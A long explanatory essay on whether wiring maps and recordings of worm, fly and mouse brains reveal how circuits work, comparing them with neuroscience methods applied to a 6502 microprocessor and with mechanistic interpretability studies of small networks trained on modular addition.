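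The result also suggests that wireless signals account for a small part of the responses overall. Matthew Creamer told The Transmitter that they may still be very important for any individual connection, and that differences between worms could hide some of their effect. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, called the causal link between wiring and function potentially a significant advance, but pointed out that the model doesn't show people where the causality comes from. Someone who wants to know why a worm turned left would still have to work that out from the fitted numbers.

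### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx*, a short paper published in the journal eLife in 2026, showed that a simulated animal's convincing behavior can prove little about the model of the nervous system inside it. The researchers connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly. They fixed the strengths of the worm's connections according to synapse counts, and the signs according to each neuron's chemical transmitter. They connected the sensors on the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, so a neuron for detecting smells might receive the angle of a knee. An artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The researchers trained only this network, rewarding it for imitating the movements of real flies, and the simulated fly walked realistically.

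The worm has no legs, and its whole nervous system has fewer neurons than a fly uses to control its legs. The worm's wiring didn't need to contain anything about walking, because the trained network could learn that. The trained network only needed a pattern of activity from the worm that was varied enough to keep time with the moving legs. The researchers suspected that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

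The researchers did not test whether the worm's particular wiring mattered, and the journal's reviewers objected. One asked them to replace the worm's connectome with a shuffled or random one. Others were not sure the result was meaningless. Worms crawl by making rhythmic waves, so the training may have found a real rhythm in the worm's wiring and used it to move the legs. The walking shows nothing about worms, because it would look the same whether the worm's circuits supplied a useful rhythm or any set of connections would have worked.

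According to one reviewer, the paper was mainly a response to Eon Systems, a company that had described its simulated fly as an uploaded brain. The paper's warning applies more to some simulations that combine a connectome with a body than to others. In the fly experiment described earlier, nobody trained the network that steered towards odours, and a rewired version found far fewer of them. Creamer and his colleagues also compared real wiring with shuffled wiring. The real wiring did better in both comparisons, so it must have contributed something.

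Another reviewer asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was bad if they hadn't built it to be absurd. They couldn't have found out by making it imitate walking better. In the three-neuron example, two opposite sets of signs produced the same approach to food, and a model with thousands of adjustable numbers can reproduce behaviour from the wrong causes in many more ways. A more informative test would be to silence a neuron in the model, predict what the animal will do, and then silence the same neuron in the animal.

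### Three decades of simulated worms

People have been trying to simulate the worm since at least 1991, when two researchers published a physical model of how it crawls. Asterisk describes what followed. In the late 1990s, teams in Oregon and Japan announced more ambitious plans that never got going. In 2004, a project at Hiroshima University produced a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head and did little else. Its makers didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that gave the right response.

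OpenWorm, a volunteer effort to build a complete open-source simulation of the worm, grew out of a New Year's resolution that an engineer posted on Twitter in 2010. At about the same time, David Dalrymple, then at MIT, started a rival project to collect the missing data by stimulating living worms with light. In 2011 Dalrymple wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project the following year. Skuhersky judges that, for lack of data, OpenWorm has made no substantial progress in the past decade towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain.

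Partial models have improved. Shlizerman and Kim (2019), in *Dynamic Worm*, connected 279 simulated neurons to muscles and a body, and made the body crawl by injecting current into chosen neurons. *Explanatory power of C elegans neural models*, a LessWrong forum post, argued that explanations drawn from such models deserve very little weight while the signs of the connections are unknown. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) covers a smaller group of neurons that control movement, and bases their properties on recordings as well as wiring. It reproduces the worm's seemingly random switching between forward and backward movement. But in September 2026 *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

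OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), a design document for its current model, sets the goal of matching the movement of real worms to within 15%. That is a sensible check on an engineering project, but given the digital sphinx, matching the movement would be weak evidence that the model's neurons were right.

### The case for recording everything

In a comment on a 2025 essay proposing another attempt, a reader asked why it should succeed where OpenWorm had not. Haspel, Baker and colleagues had already answered this in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023). They credit OpenWorm with a large step in the right direction, but argue that nobody had done the experiments it needed. They write that degeneracy makes it "essentially impossible" to estimate how neurons affect one another from behaviour, or from watching their activity without intervening.

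They propose to measure how each neuron's output depends on all its inputs, then assemble these rules into a simulation. Each neuron in their engineered worms would have a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light, so a typical worm would have about two such neurons. A flash would activate them together while a microscope recorded the rest. Tubes and pumps would move the worms in and out automatically. The researchers estimate that one machine running continuously could process about 50,000 worms a year, which they believe would be enough to test every pair of neurons.

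Skuhersky bases his case on tools that became available after the earlier projects stalled. Researchers could measure about three neurons at a time with electrodes. Brighter calcium indicators and microscopes that scan with a sheet of light now let them record activity across the worm's whole brain. He expects machine learning to extract the strength of every connection from these recordings.

In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) want to map the worm's molecules as well as its wiring. Existing data on wiring, genes and activity came from different worms, which makes them hard to combine. Boyden and Körding would record one worm's activity, then enlarge its preserved body with a swelling gel to map the wiring and key molecules of the same animal. They would test the resulting model by removing an ion channel from it and comparing it with a living worm that lacks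 the same channel.

Boyden, Körding and Skuhersky all co-wrote the paper by Haspel and colleagues, so these are not three independent forecasts. The proposal also has to account for combinations of inputs, because a neuron may respond to two or three together in a way that none of them predicts alone. Testing all of the roughly 4.5 million possible trios of neurons would take one machine about 90 years at one trio per worm. Many trios have no common target and could be skipped, but a model would still have to predict many cases that nobody had measured.

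Learning is another difficulty. Haspel and colleagues leave it out of their first set of target behaviours because it takes longer than their recordings. But *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* reports that worms can learn within a trial of about a minute, so averaging over trials can blur the changes a simulation would need. Kyllmann and Keesey similarly point out that models built from wiring simulate a brain in a single state, while the living brain keeps changing.

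A worm simulation that passed tests like Boyden and Körding's would give biologists much of what Belrose said brains lack. They could copy it, reset it and use gradient descent to search for a change in its connections that produced a chosen behaviour, but they would then have to make that change in a living worm. Haspel and colleagues regard a validated simulation as only the first step towards an explanation, which would come from experiments on the simulation.

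## Fly and mouse brains: adding recordings to the wiring map

A fruit fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system. The Princeton team tried to test every ordered pair of neurons in the worm's head, but doing the same for the fly's brain would mean testing about 19 billion pairs. Researchers who work on flies and mice therefore depend more on inference. They use a wiring map to rule out most of the ways a circuit could work, then use recordings or other evidence to choose among the rest.

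### A whole fly brain

The FlyWire consortium published the first wiring map of a whole adult fly brain in 2024, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Another team had already sliced and photographed the brain of a seven-day-old female. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice. Correcting its mistakes took about 33 person-years of work by people including paid proofreaders, scientists from more than 50 laboratories, and top players of an online neuron-tracing game. Some members noticed from a lopsided structure in the brain that the photographs were mirror images, so the consortium had to correct its left and right labels.

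The finished map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. When proofreaders rechecked 826 neurons, they changed very little. The gaps are mostly in the finest branches. The software detected about 130 million synapses, each with a sending and a receiving site. The team could attach 94% of the sending sites to a neuron but only 45% of the receiving sites, most of which lie on thin twigs that the software had failed to join to their neurons. Raising the 45% to 50% would mean proofreading more than 700,000 further fragments. For most purposes, the researchers count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, which leaves 2.7 million connections. Strong connections are therefore much better known than weak ones.

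The photographs were too coarse to show electrical synapses. The researchers could guess whether each chemical synapse excites or inhibits, because software can predict from a synapse's appearance which transmitter it releases. They assumed that each neuron releases only one transmitter, that acetylcholine excites, and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. They warn that the prediction could be wrong for any given synapse, and some fly neurons are known to release more than one transmitter.

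Even so, the map suggested how some circuits work. A fly has three simple eyes on top of its head, which detect little more than brightness. The researchers followed the connections from these eyes to neurons that control the head and body. Those neurons receive inhibition from the simple eye on their own side and a closely matching amount of excitation from the one on the other side, so a difference in brightness should activate them. The researchers inferred that the fly rolls to turn its simple eyes towards the light. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) similarly predicted that six types of visual neuron help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. These are good hypotheses, like those Martin Chalfie used to decide where to aim his laser in the worm, and they need the same sort of experiment to confirm them.

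### A mouse that watched films first

In 1979 Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, said neuroscientists could not hope for such things as "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" along with the activity of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes how the MICrONS project came close to this in 2025.

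The researchers began with a living mouse whose excitatory neurons glowed when active. In 14 sessions over about a week, it stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched film clips, sports videos and artificial patterns for about 84 minutes at a time. A microscope recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons. The team played six of the clips ten times in each session to see which neurons responded reliably.

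Then the researchers killed the mouse and cut the same piece of its brain into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 millionths of a millimetre thick. Staff watched the cutting machine in shifts for 12 days and nights, ready to stop it, because losing several slices in a row could have made the neurons impossible to trace. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices. To link the recordings to the map, experts picked out almost 3,000 landmarks that appeared in both, mainly cell bodies and branching blood vessels. They then matched 15,439 neurons by hand, and software matched more somewhat less accurately.

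The software found 524 million synapses, but proofreading is slow, and by September 2024 people had corrected the outgoing fibres of only 1,433 neurons. The paper follows one of these neurons, which makes 1,412 synapses. Of those, 1,053 lead to an identifiable cell and 365 to a cell with a matching recording. So even for a carefully checked neuron, the team knew both the connection and the partner's activity for only about a quarter of its outputs.

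That was enough to test the old idea that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. The idea held across the layers of the cortex and between visual areas. To compare neurons fairly, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used an artificial neural network trained to predict each neuron's response to any video, then compared the predictions. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network of this kind that learned from the mouse's responses to natural videos, and relates what it learned about each neuron to the neuron's anatomy. Researchers can try new videos on such a network instead of on the mouse. But its weights are not the mouse's synapses, so they don't show which synapse a surgeon would need to change.

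### Training a model to supply the missing values

The worm model by Creamer and colleagues used recordings to find the connection strengths missing from the map. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tried to do without recordings. They reasoned that if they knew a circuit's wiring and its task, they could search for the missing values that made it perform the task well.

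Their circuit was the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, taken from earlier maps of small pieces of the system. The researchers treated the eye as a grid of identical columns and gave all neurons of one type the same properties. They assumed that ten synapses between two given types are twice as strong as five, but did not assume a strength for a single synapse. This reduced the unknowns to 734. Each type of neuron has two, which set its resting level and how quickly it responds, and each connection between types has one. Without the map, the team would have had to estimate well over a million unknowns.

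They then showed the model videos and used gradient descent to adjust the 734 values until it could estimate how things were moving. A second network translated the model's activity into that estimate, much as a trained network turned the worm's activity into leg movements in *The digital sphinx*. But this network received activity from only a single instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion unless the fly's circuit had already done so. The researchers also judged the model by its individual neurons rather than by how well it did the task.

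Biologists already knew for 32 of the cell types whether they respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer. Together, the ten best of 50 trained models predicted all 32 correctly. They also identified T4 and T5, the two families of neurons known to detect the direction of motion. Overall, the predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, though the best group of models got the response of one cell type, Tm4, wrong. Models with the real wiring but random values instead of trained ones for the unknowns still separated brightening from dimming, but they predicted poorly which way the motion detectors were tuned.

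This model is the clearest success so far for the idea that a wiring map plus an optimiser can reveal how a brain circuit works. It helped that biologists had studied fly motion vision for decades and knew what task to set. The model leaves out electrical synapses and chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and it covers only one of the visual system's functions. Few people could write down a score that captures the purpose of the fly's whole brain.

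The 50 models also differed in their predictions for T4c, a subtype of motion detector that responds to upward motion in real flies. T4c preferred upward motion in some models, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in a third group. All the models had the same wiring, and the groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The upward group's error was therefore the lowest, but it was less than half a percent below the downward group's. In the downward group, two types of neuron that inhibit T4c had swapped roles, each responding to the change in light that should have activated the other. Knowing that T4c prefers upward motion in real flies was enough to pick out the models in which both of those types were also right.

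*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) used pairs of simulated networks to study how many neurons someone would have to record to settle such questions in general. One network, the teacher, stood for a brain. The other, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its neurons, and had to learn these by imitation. When the student learned only to match the teacher's performance on a task, its neurons often behaved differently from the teacher's. When it also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons came to behave like the teacher's too. The number of recordings needed depended mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contained, and much less on the size of the network. If thousands of neurons share a few patterns of activity, a small sample captures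 most of what they do. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, which models the mammalian cortex, reaches the same conclusion for brain models in general.

Lappalainen and colleagues found that sparse wiring also makes a network's activity easier to predict. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict each network's activity from its wiring and its task. The typical correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.85 when each neuron connected to only 10% of its possible partners, but 0.38 when it connected to 80%. This is encouraging because brains are sparsely wired. When the predictions also used rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

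Experimenters know the equations behind a simulated teacher, but not those behind a real brain. The best way to check a model of a real brain is to change something in the brain and see whether the model predicted the result. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes doing this across the fly brain, to turn the map of connections into a map of how neurons affect one another. In the paper's simulations, activity stayed mostly within small, independent groups of neurons. If this is also true in living flies, their brains would be easier to edit, because stimulating one group would hardly disturb the others. But nearly all neurons in the fly's central brain are within a few connections of one another, so signals could spread widely, and only experiments on living flies can show how far they do.

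### Many settings, one rhythm

Mapping a brain at this level of detail destroys it, so any edit worked out from the map has to be made in a different animal. Whether the edit works there depends on how similar the two animals' parameters are.

The best-known evidence on this comes from crabs and lobsters. A cluster of about 30 neurons controls their stomach muscles, and some of these neurons fire in a regular rhythm in which three groups take turns. Biologists have known the wiring for decades. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the animal must set its synapses and neurons to produce the rhythm. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different electrical properties, and each synapse had five or six possible strengths. They simulated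 every combination, more than 20 million circuits.

About a fifth of the circuits produced a rhythm of the right general type, and some 450,000 matched the timing of recordings from living lobsters. The settings of these circuits varied widely. A synapse could be strong in one circuit and weak or absent in another, yet their rhythms looked almost identical because the rest of the circuit compensated. This is degeneracy on a much larger scale than in the two fan controllers, and in a circuit whose wiring is fully known.

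The same edit can affect two animals differently even if they behave the same. Suppose that a neuron's activity equals the excitation it receives minus the inhibition. In one animal this is 10 − 6 = 4, and in another it is 5 − 1 = 4. An experimenter finds that setting the inhibition to 3 usefully raises the first animal's activity to 7. In the second animal, the same edit lowers the activity to 2. Halving the inhibition would raise the activity in both, but to 7 in the first and only 4.5 in the second. The experimenter would therefore need measurements from the second animal before editing it.

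Real flies appear to vary in this way. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares the FlyWire brain with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. The two had similar numbers of most types of cell, and connections that had more than ten synapses or supplied over 1% of a neuron's input nearly always appeared in both. But the number of synapses in a connection was "surprisingly variable", even between the two halves of one brain. The most common type of cell in the mushroom body, which the fly needs for learning about smells, was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other.

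An edit aimed at a whole cell type or a strong connection therefore has a fair chance of working in another fly. An edit aimed at the exact strength of a synapse, or at something a particular fly has learned, probably won't transfer. Exact copies of a language model avoid this problem, but two models trained from different random starting weights are more like two flies.

### Changing memories and moods without a map

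Without a wiring map, researchers have changed what mice remember and how some people feel. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. The team engineered the mice so that neurons in one part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, became sensitive to light if they were active during a chosen period. A drug in the mice's food prevented this change the rest of the time.

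The mice first explored a harmless chamber while the labelling was on. The next day, in a different chamber, the researchers gave them mild foot shocks and used light to reactivate the labelled neurons. The mice froze, a sign of fear, when they returned to the first chamber, but not in a third chamber that was new to them. Labelling cells in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus did not produce the false memory.

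The mouse's own activity marked the neurons that stood for the chamber, so the team never had to work out which ones they were. The researchers arranged for two events to happen together, and the mouse's brain linked them by its usual way of learning, without anyone choosing which synapses to strengthen. In this respect the experiment resembled fine-tuning. It worked because the researchers wanted something the mouse could already learn, a link between a place and a shock. They could not have used a map to work out how to write a memory for which no experience had marked the cells.

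Treatments for depression act on far larger targets. In *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, Mayberg, Lozano and colleagues (2005) used brain scans to choose a region deep in the front of the brain that was overactive in depressed patients and became less active when treatment helped. They implanted electrodes next to it in six people whom other treatments had failed, and four had a striking and lasting recovery. But Holtzheimer, Husain and colleagues (2017) found little benefit when they tested the same target in 90 patients, in *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*. After six months, 20% of those with the current switched on had improved substantially, compared with 17% of those with it off.

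An electrode like this affects tissue for a few millimetres around it. The cubic millimetre of mouse brain that MICrONS mapped held half a billion synapses, so the current reaches a very large number of connections at once, including fibres passing through to other regions. The paths of those fibres also differ between patients, which may help explain why stimulating the same target helped some people but did little for others.

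In *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021) responded to such differences by searching for a target in one patient. They placed temporary electrodes at several sites in her brain and tested stimulation over ten days. They found a site where stimulation reliably relieved her symptoms, and a pattern of activity in her amygdala that appeared when her symptoms were bad. They then implanted a device that stimulated that site whenever it detected the pattern, and her depression lifted. A result from one patient doesn't show that the method works in general. But the method is close to what Pope and Belrose recommend for AI, since the team searched for a change that improved a score without first explaining the circuit. They could try only a handful of sites, though, and had no gradients to guide them.

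### What the wiring could reveal about a brain's design

Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, argue for mapping more brains anyway. Viren Jain leads Google's connectomics team and Jeff Lichtman is a Harvard neuroscientist, so both have a stake in this work. They concede to sceptics that, after four decades, nobody has combined the worm's genes, wiring and behaviour into a single account. They attribute this to evolution, which accumulates odd fixes that make a brain relatively hard to explain simply.

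They therefore propose a different standard, under which people understand a circuit if they can simulate its activity, predict what would happen if someone silenced a neuron or cut a connection, and generate artificial wiring that nobody could tell from the real thing. They expect AI to do much of this, for example by estimating synaptic strengths from a map combined with sparse recordings. The fly vision model partly meets the first requirement. The second is the most useful for anyone who wants to improve a brain, because it would let them try edits on a computer first.

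Maps are also getting faster to make. Jain and Lichtman note that the first worm connectome took a decade, while a later project finished eight in two years. The larval zebrafish is promising because it is nearly transparent, so researchers can watch its neurons while it behaves. A map released in October 2025 covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, whereas FlyWire's covers only a female's brain. Researchers still can't map a whole mouse brain, and the largest map of human brain tissue covers about a millionth of a brain.

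Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who helps fund brain mapping, gives a different reason for wanting the maps. In an interview with him, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that having a connectome is like seeing a language model's weights, and researchers can already see every weight but still can't explain why the model is intelligent. People's knowledge of language models, such as their architecture and how they learn, comes from having built them.

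Marblestone agreed that nobody should expect to trace how a brain represents the Golden Gate Bridge, which is bound to be a complicated learned pattern. He wants to know the brain's architecture, its learning rules and what it starts with. A language model's developers keep these in code, separate from the weights. A brain has no such code apart from its genome, so whatever directs its learning must be somewhere in its physical structure, where a map might reveal it. He regards a connectome as a huge set of constraints on theories of how the brain learns. It could show, for instance, how many kinds of dopamine signal there are, or whether the front of the brain connects to the hearing areas the same way it connects to the visual ones. Finding this out one experiment at a time is extremely slow.

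In his Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he explains where he would look. He builds on a theory by Steven Byrnes, who took part in the white-box debate, that the brain has two main parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything from experience. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by evolution and supplies the rewards that determine what the larger part learns. On this view, squirrels and humans have similar learning machinery, but squirrels find acorns rewarding and humans find one another's faces and voices rewarding.

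Some evidence fits this theory. A 2023 study found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. The fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its mushroom body. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal how closely each note matches a remembered song, but this error correction stops when the bird sings to a mate. Marblestone admits that the theory is far from confirmed in its details, and a greater variety of cells in one region doesn't show what those cells reward.

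If the theory is right, an animal's values should be found in a fairly small and stereotyped part of its brain, which should vary less between individuals than what they have learned. That would make it easier to copy an edit from one animal to another, at least for innate drives. Researchers have already found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

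An ordinary electron microscope map would miss many of the molecules involved. E11 Bio, a research organisation that Marblestone supports, is developing maps that label these molecules, and hopes to cut the cost of a mouse connectome from several billion dollars to a few tens of millions. Marblestone says that even these maps would not show synaptic strengths, and researchers would have to train a model to predict activity from the structure.

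## A microprocessor and a network that adds: two fully readable systems

Every map of a brain is incomplete, so neuroscientists who fail to explain a circuit can usually blame missing data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ruled out that explanation by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip that engineers understand completely.

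### A chip as a laboratory animal

An earlier team had stripped the casing from several of these chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors, the chip's tiny electrical switches. The wiring diagram was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run Atari games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as if they were an animal's three behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so the games only started up. But the researchers could record the activity of every transistor and wire, and disable any part.

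They first applied an algorithm for finding cell types in connectomes to the chip's wiring. It sorted the transistors in one region into groups, such as those that store information and those that control access to three small memories called registers. The groups reflected real features of the circuit, but they weren't types of transistor, because the chip has only one type. They also did little to explain how the chip computes.

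For the recordings, Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as a nerve impulse. Some transistors switched at rates that depended on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular sights, but the five they singled out had no direct role in setting brightness. As with neurons, most pairs of transistors were barely correlated, but a group of 64 was far from independent. Activity averaged over small areas of the chip had rhythms like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

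Another method tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. It correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the link in the other direction. The last analysis reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six shared patterns. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but finding them explains little about how the chip processes information.

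### No transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording also disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each of the three games could still draw its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of 186 others stopped only one game, and disabling any one of the rest stopped two.

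Each transistor performs a small step in some simple operation, such as adding two digits, and the chip uses it in any program that needs that step. Calling one of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be misleading. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. Disabling it would stop only the games that need that carry before their first frame. With a different set of games, or a longer test, the same transistor might matter to all of them or to none.

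In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Removing a part can show that it matters without showing what it does. Even concluding that it matters needs care, because the rest of the system reacts to the loss. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. An earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, describes a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and discovers that the video card is necessary for video.

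An engineer would explain the chip differently. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add the contents of two registers. A decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals that switch on the arithmetic unit, which adds the numbers and stores the result. Then the chip fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for eight-digit binary numbers. This adder is built from one-digit adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. At every level, the engineer can say how a part's outputs depend on its inputs, and usually knows other ways to build a part that does the same job. The engineer can therefore work out what a broken transistor would do to a program nobody has run yet, which isn't possible from a list of the games that each transistor stopped.

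### Is a brain enough like a chip?

According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some neuroscientists who heard Jonas present the work accused him of attacking a straw man. Others, such as Anthony Zador, thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary from moment to moment, have backup circuits, and evolved over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the chip to exact specifications. A chip's software is also separate from its hardware, while a brain rewires itself as it learns.

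Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips are very different, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to explain. It behaves the same way every time, it has one kind of transistor, and experimenters can reach all of it. This is a good answer to the point about variability, but a weaker one to the point about software. The instructions for Donkey Kong came on a cartridge, outside the processor, so no wiring diagram of the processor could have revealed them. By contrast, a brain stores what it has learned in its synapses, and a language model in its weights.

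The researchers also admit that disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They still needed the wiring diagram to simulate the chip. Kording has since joined the campaign to stimulate and record every neuron in the worm.

Researchers also couldn't compute gradients through the original simulation, and many modern methods for explaining AI need them. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) presents a version of the whole games console with gradients, so researchers can check whether those methods give the right answers about a machine whose workings they already know.

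### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) thoroughly explained a system that nobody had designed part by part. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding on a clock face with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network's published dimensions imply about 226,000 weights.

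The network adds by turning each number into an angle. An ordinary clock face with 12 hours is enough to show the method. Take 10 + 3, which makes 1:

1. The network looks up the cosine and sine of each number's angle. The number 10 is at 300°, which gives 0.5 and −0.866. The number 3 is at 90°, which gives 0 and 1.
2. It combines these four values into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using rules from school trigonometry. The cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the sine is −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These belong to 30°, where the 1 is.
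3. It scores every possible answer by multiplying the answer's own cosine by 0.866 and its own sine by 0.5, then adding the two. The number 1 scores 0.866 × 0.866 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which is the highest possible score. The number 2 scores 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the face, neighbours are only about 3° apart, and the right answer would score less than 0.2% higher than they do. The network solves this by using five clock faces. Adding one moves the hand 14 places on the first face, instead of one, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places on the others. This makes neighbouring numbers easy to tell apart, but on each face other pairs now sit close together. On the first, an answer that is eight too high lands 112 places past the right one, one place short of a full turn, and scores 0.998. On the second, it scores −0.99. If all five faces count equally,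 the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one scores 1.4.

### Checking the explanation by removing parts

Nanda and colleagues found the network's method by noticing that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They split the waves into their component frequencies and found that the network mainly used five. To test this, they removed individual frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five raised the error sharply, while removing any of the others did no harm. With the chip, Jonas and Kording had removed parts first and tried to guess their roles afterwards. Nanda and colleagues already had an explanation from which they could predict which removals would matter, so the test could have proved them wrong.

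By one standard that Jonas and Kording discuss, understanding a system means being able to replace part of it with a synthetic substitute. The addition network largely meets this standard. When researchers replaced 433 of its 512 main neurons with simple formulas, its error rose by only 3% and it got just as many sums right.

The researchers also used their understanding of the network, rather than gradient descent, to find an improvement. When they removed everything from the output except the five frequencies, the error fell by 70%. The practical gain was tiny because the network already got almost every sum right.

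Nanda and colleagues could also see changes during training that the score on new sums didn't show. The network first memorised its training sums, and for thousands of rounds it did badly on all the others. Then, after about 10,000 rounds, it suddenly got those right too. The researchers measured how much the network depended on the five frequencies throughout this period, and found that the rotation method had been forming gradually since about round 1,400. The sudden improvement came when the network shed the memorised answers. Even so, they couldn't predict when the jump would come, and the analysis took a lot of manual work.

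### A second method for the same sums

Other networks pass the same test using a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. Others also placed the numbers on circles but averaged the two points instead of adding the angles, a method they call the Pizza.

On the 12-hour face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. The point halfway between 7 and 6, which also make 1, lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. All pairs that make 1 have midpoints on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line, so a Pizza network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. This doesn't work for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the face. For example,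 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

When 59 numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. A Pizza network's output should favor the correct sum less strongly for those pairs, and Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the two methods apart. Both networks added perfectly with all their circles. When the researchers cut a Pizza network down to a single circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right and failed at particular distances between the two inputs. A Clock network showed no such dependence on distance.

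The strength of a network's attention largely determined which method it learned. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different parts of the input, and it can multiply values together, as the Clock requires. When the researchers weakened it, networks tended to learn the Pizza. Many networks learned neither method, and only 34% of the one-layer networks that mastered the task arranged the numbers in circles at all. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, most of which the researchers left unexplained.

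Someone who wants to edit one of these networks can't assume that an explanation of another applies, as with the lobster circuits that produce the same rhythm from different settings. But the networks' various circuits may be more alike than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract method that covers them.

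Networks that multiply also looked messy at first, because they seemed to use every frequency rather than just a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to a method of analysis that suits addition but not multiplication. Numbers can be multiplied by writing them as powers of the same base and adding the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers relabelled each number by its exponent, they found that the network was doing much the same as the addition networks. Researchers could read the weights all along, but they had lacked the right way to organise them.

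### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A single network may have more than one valid explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a tiny network on the rule that controlled the corridor fan, where the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two inner layers of three neurons each, so they could try every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 that followed the rule perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as "both" or "neither". On average, 536 sets of labels fitted each circuit, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in total.

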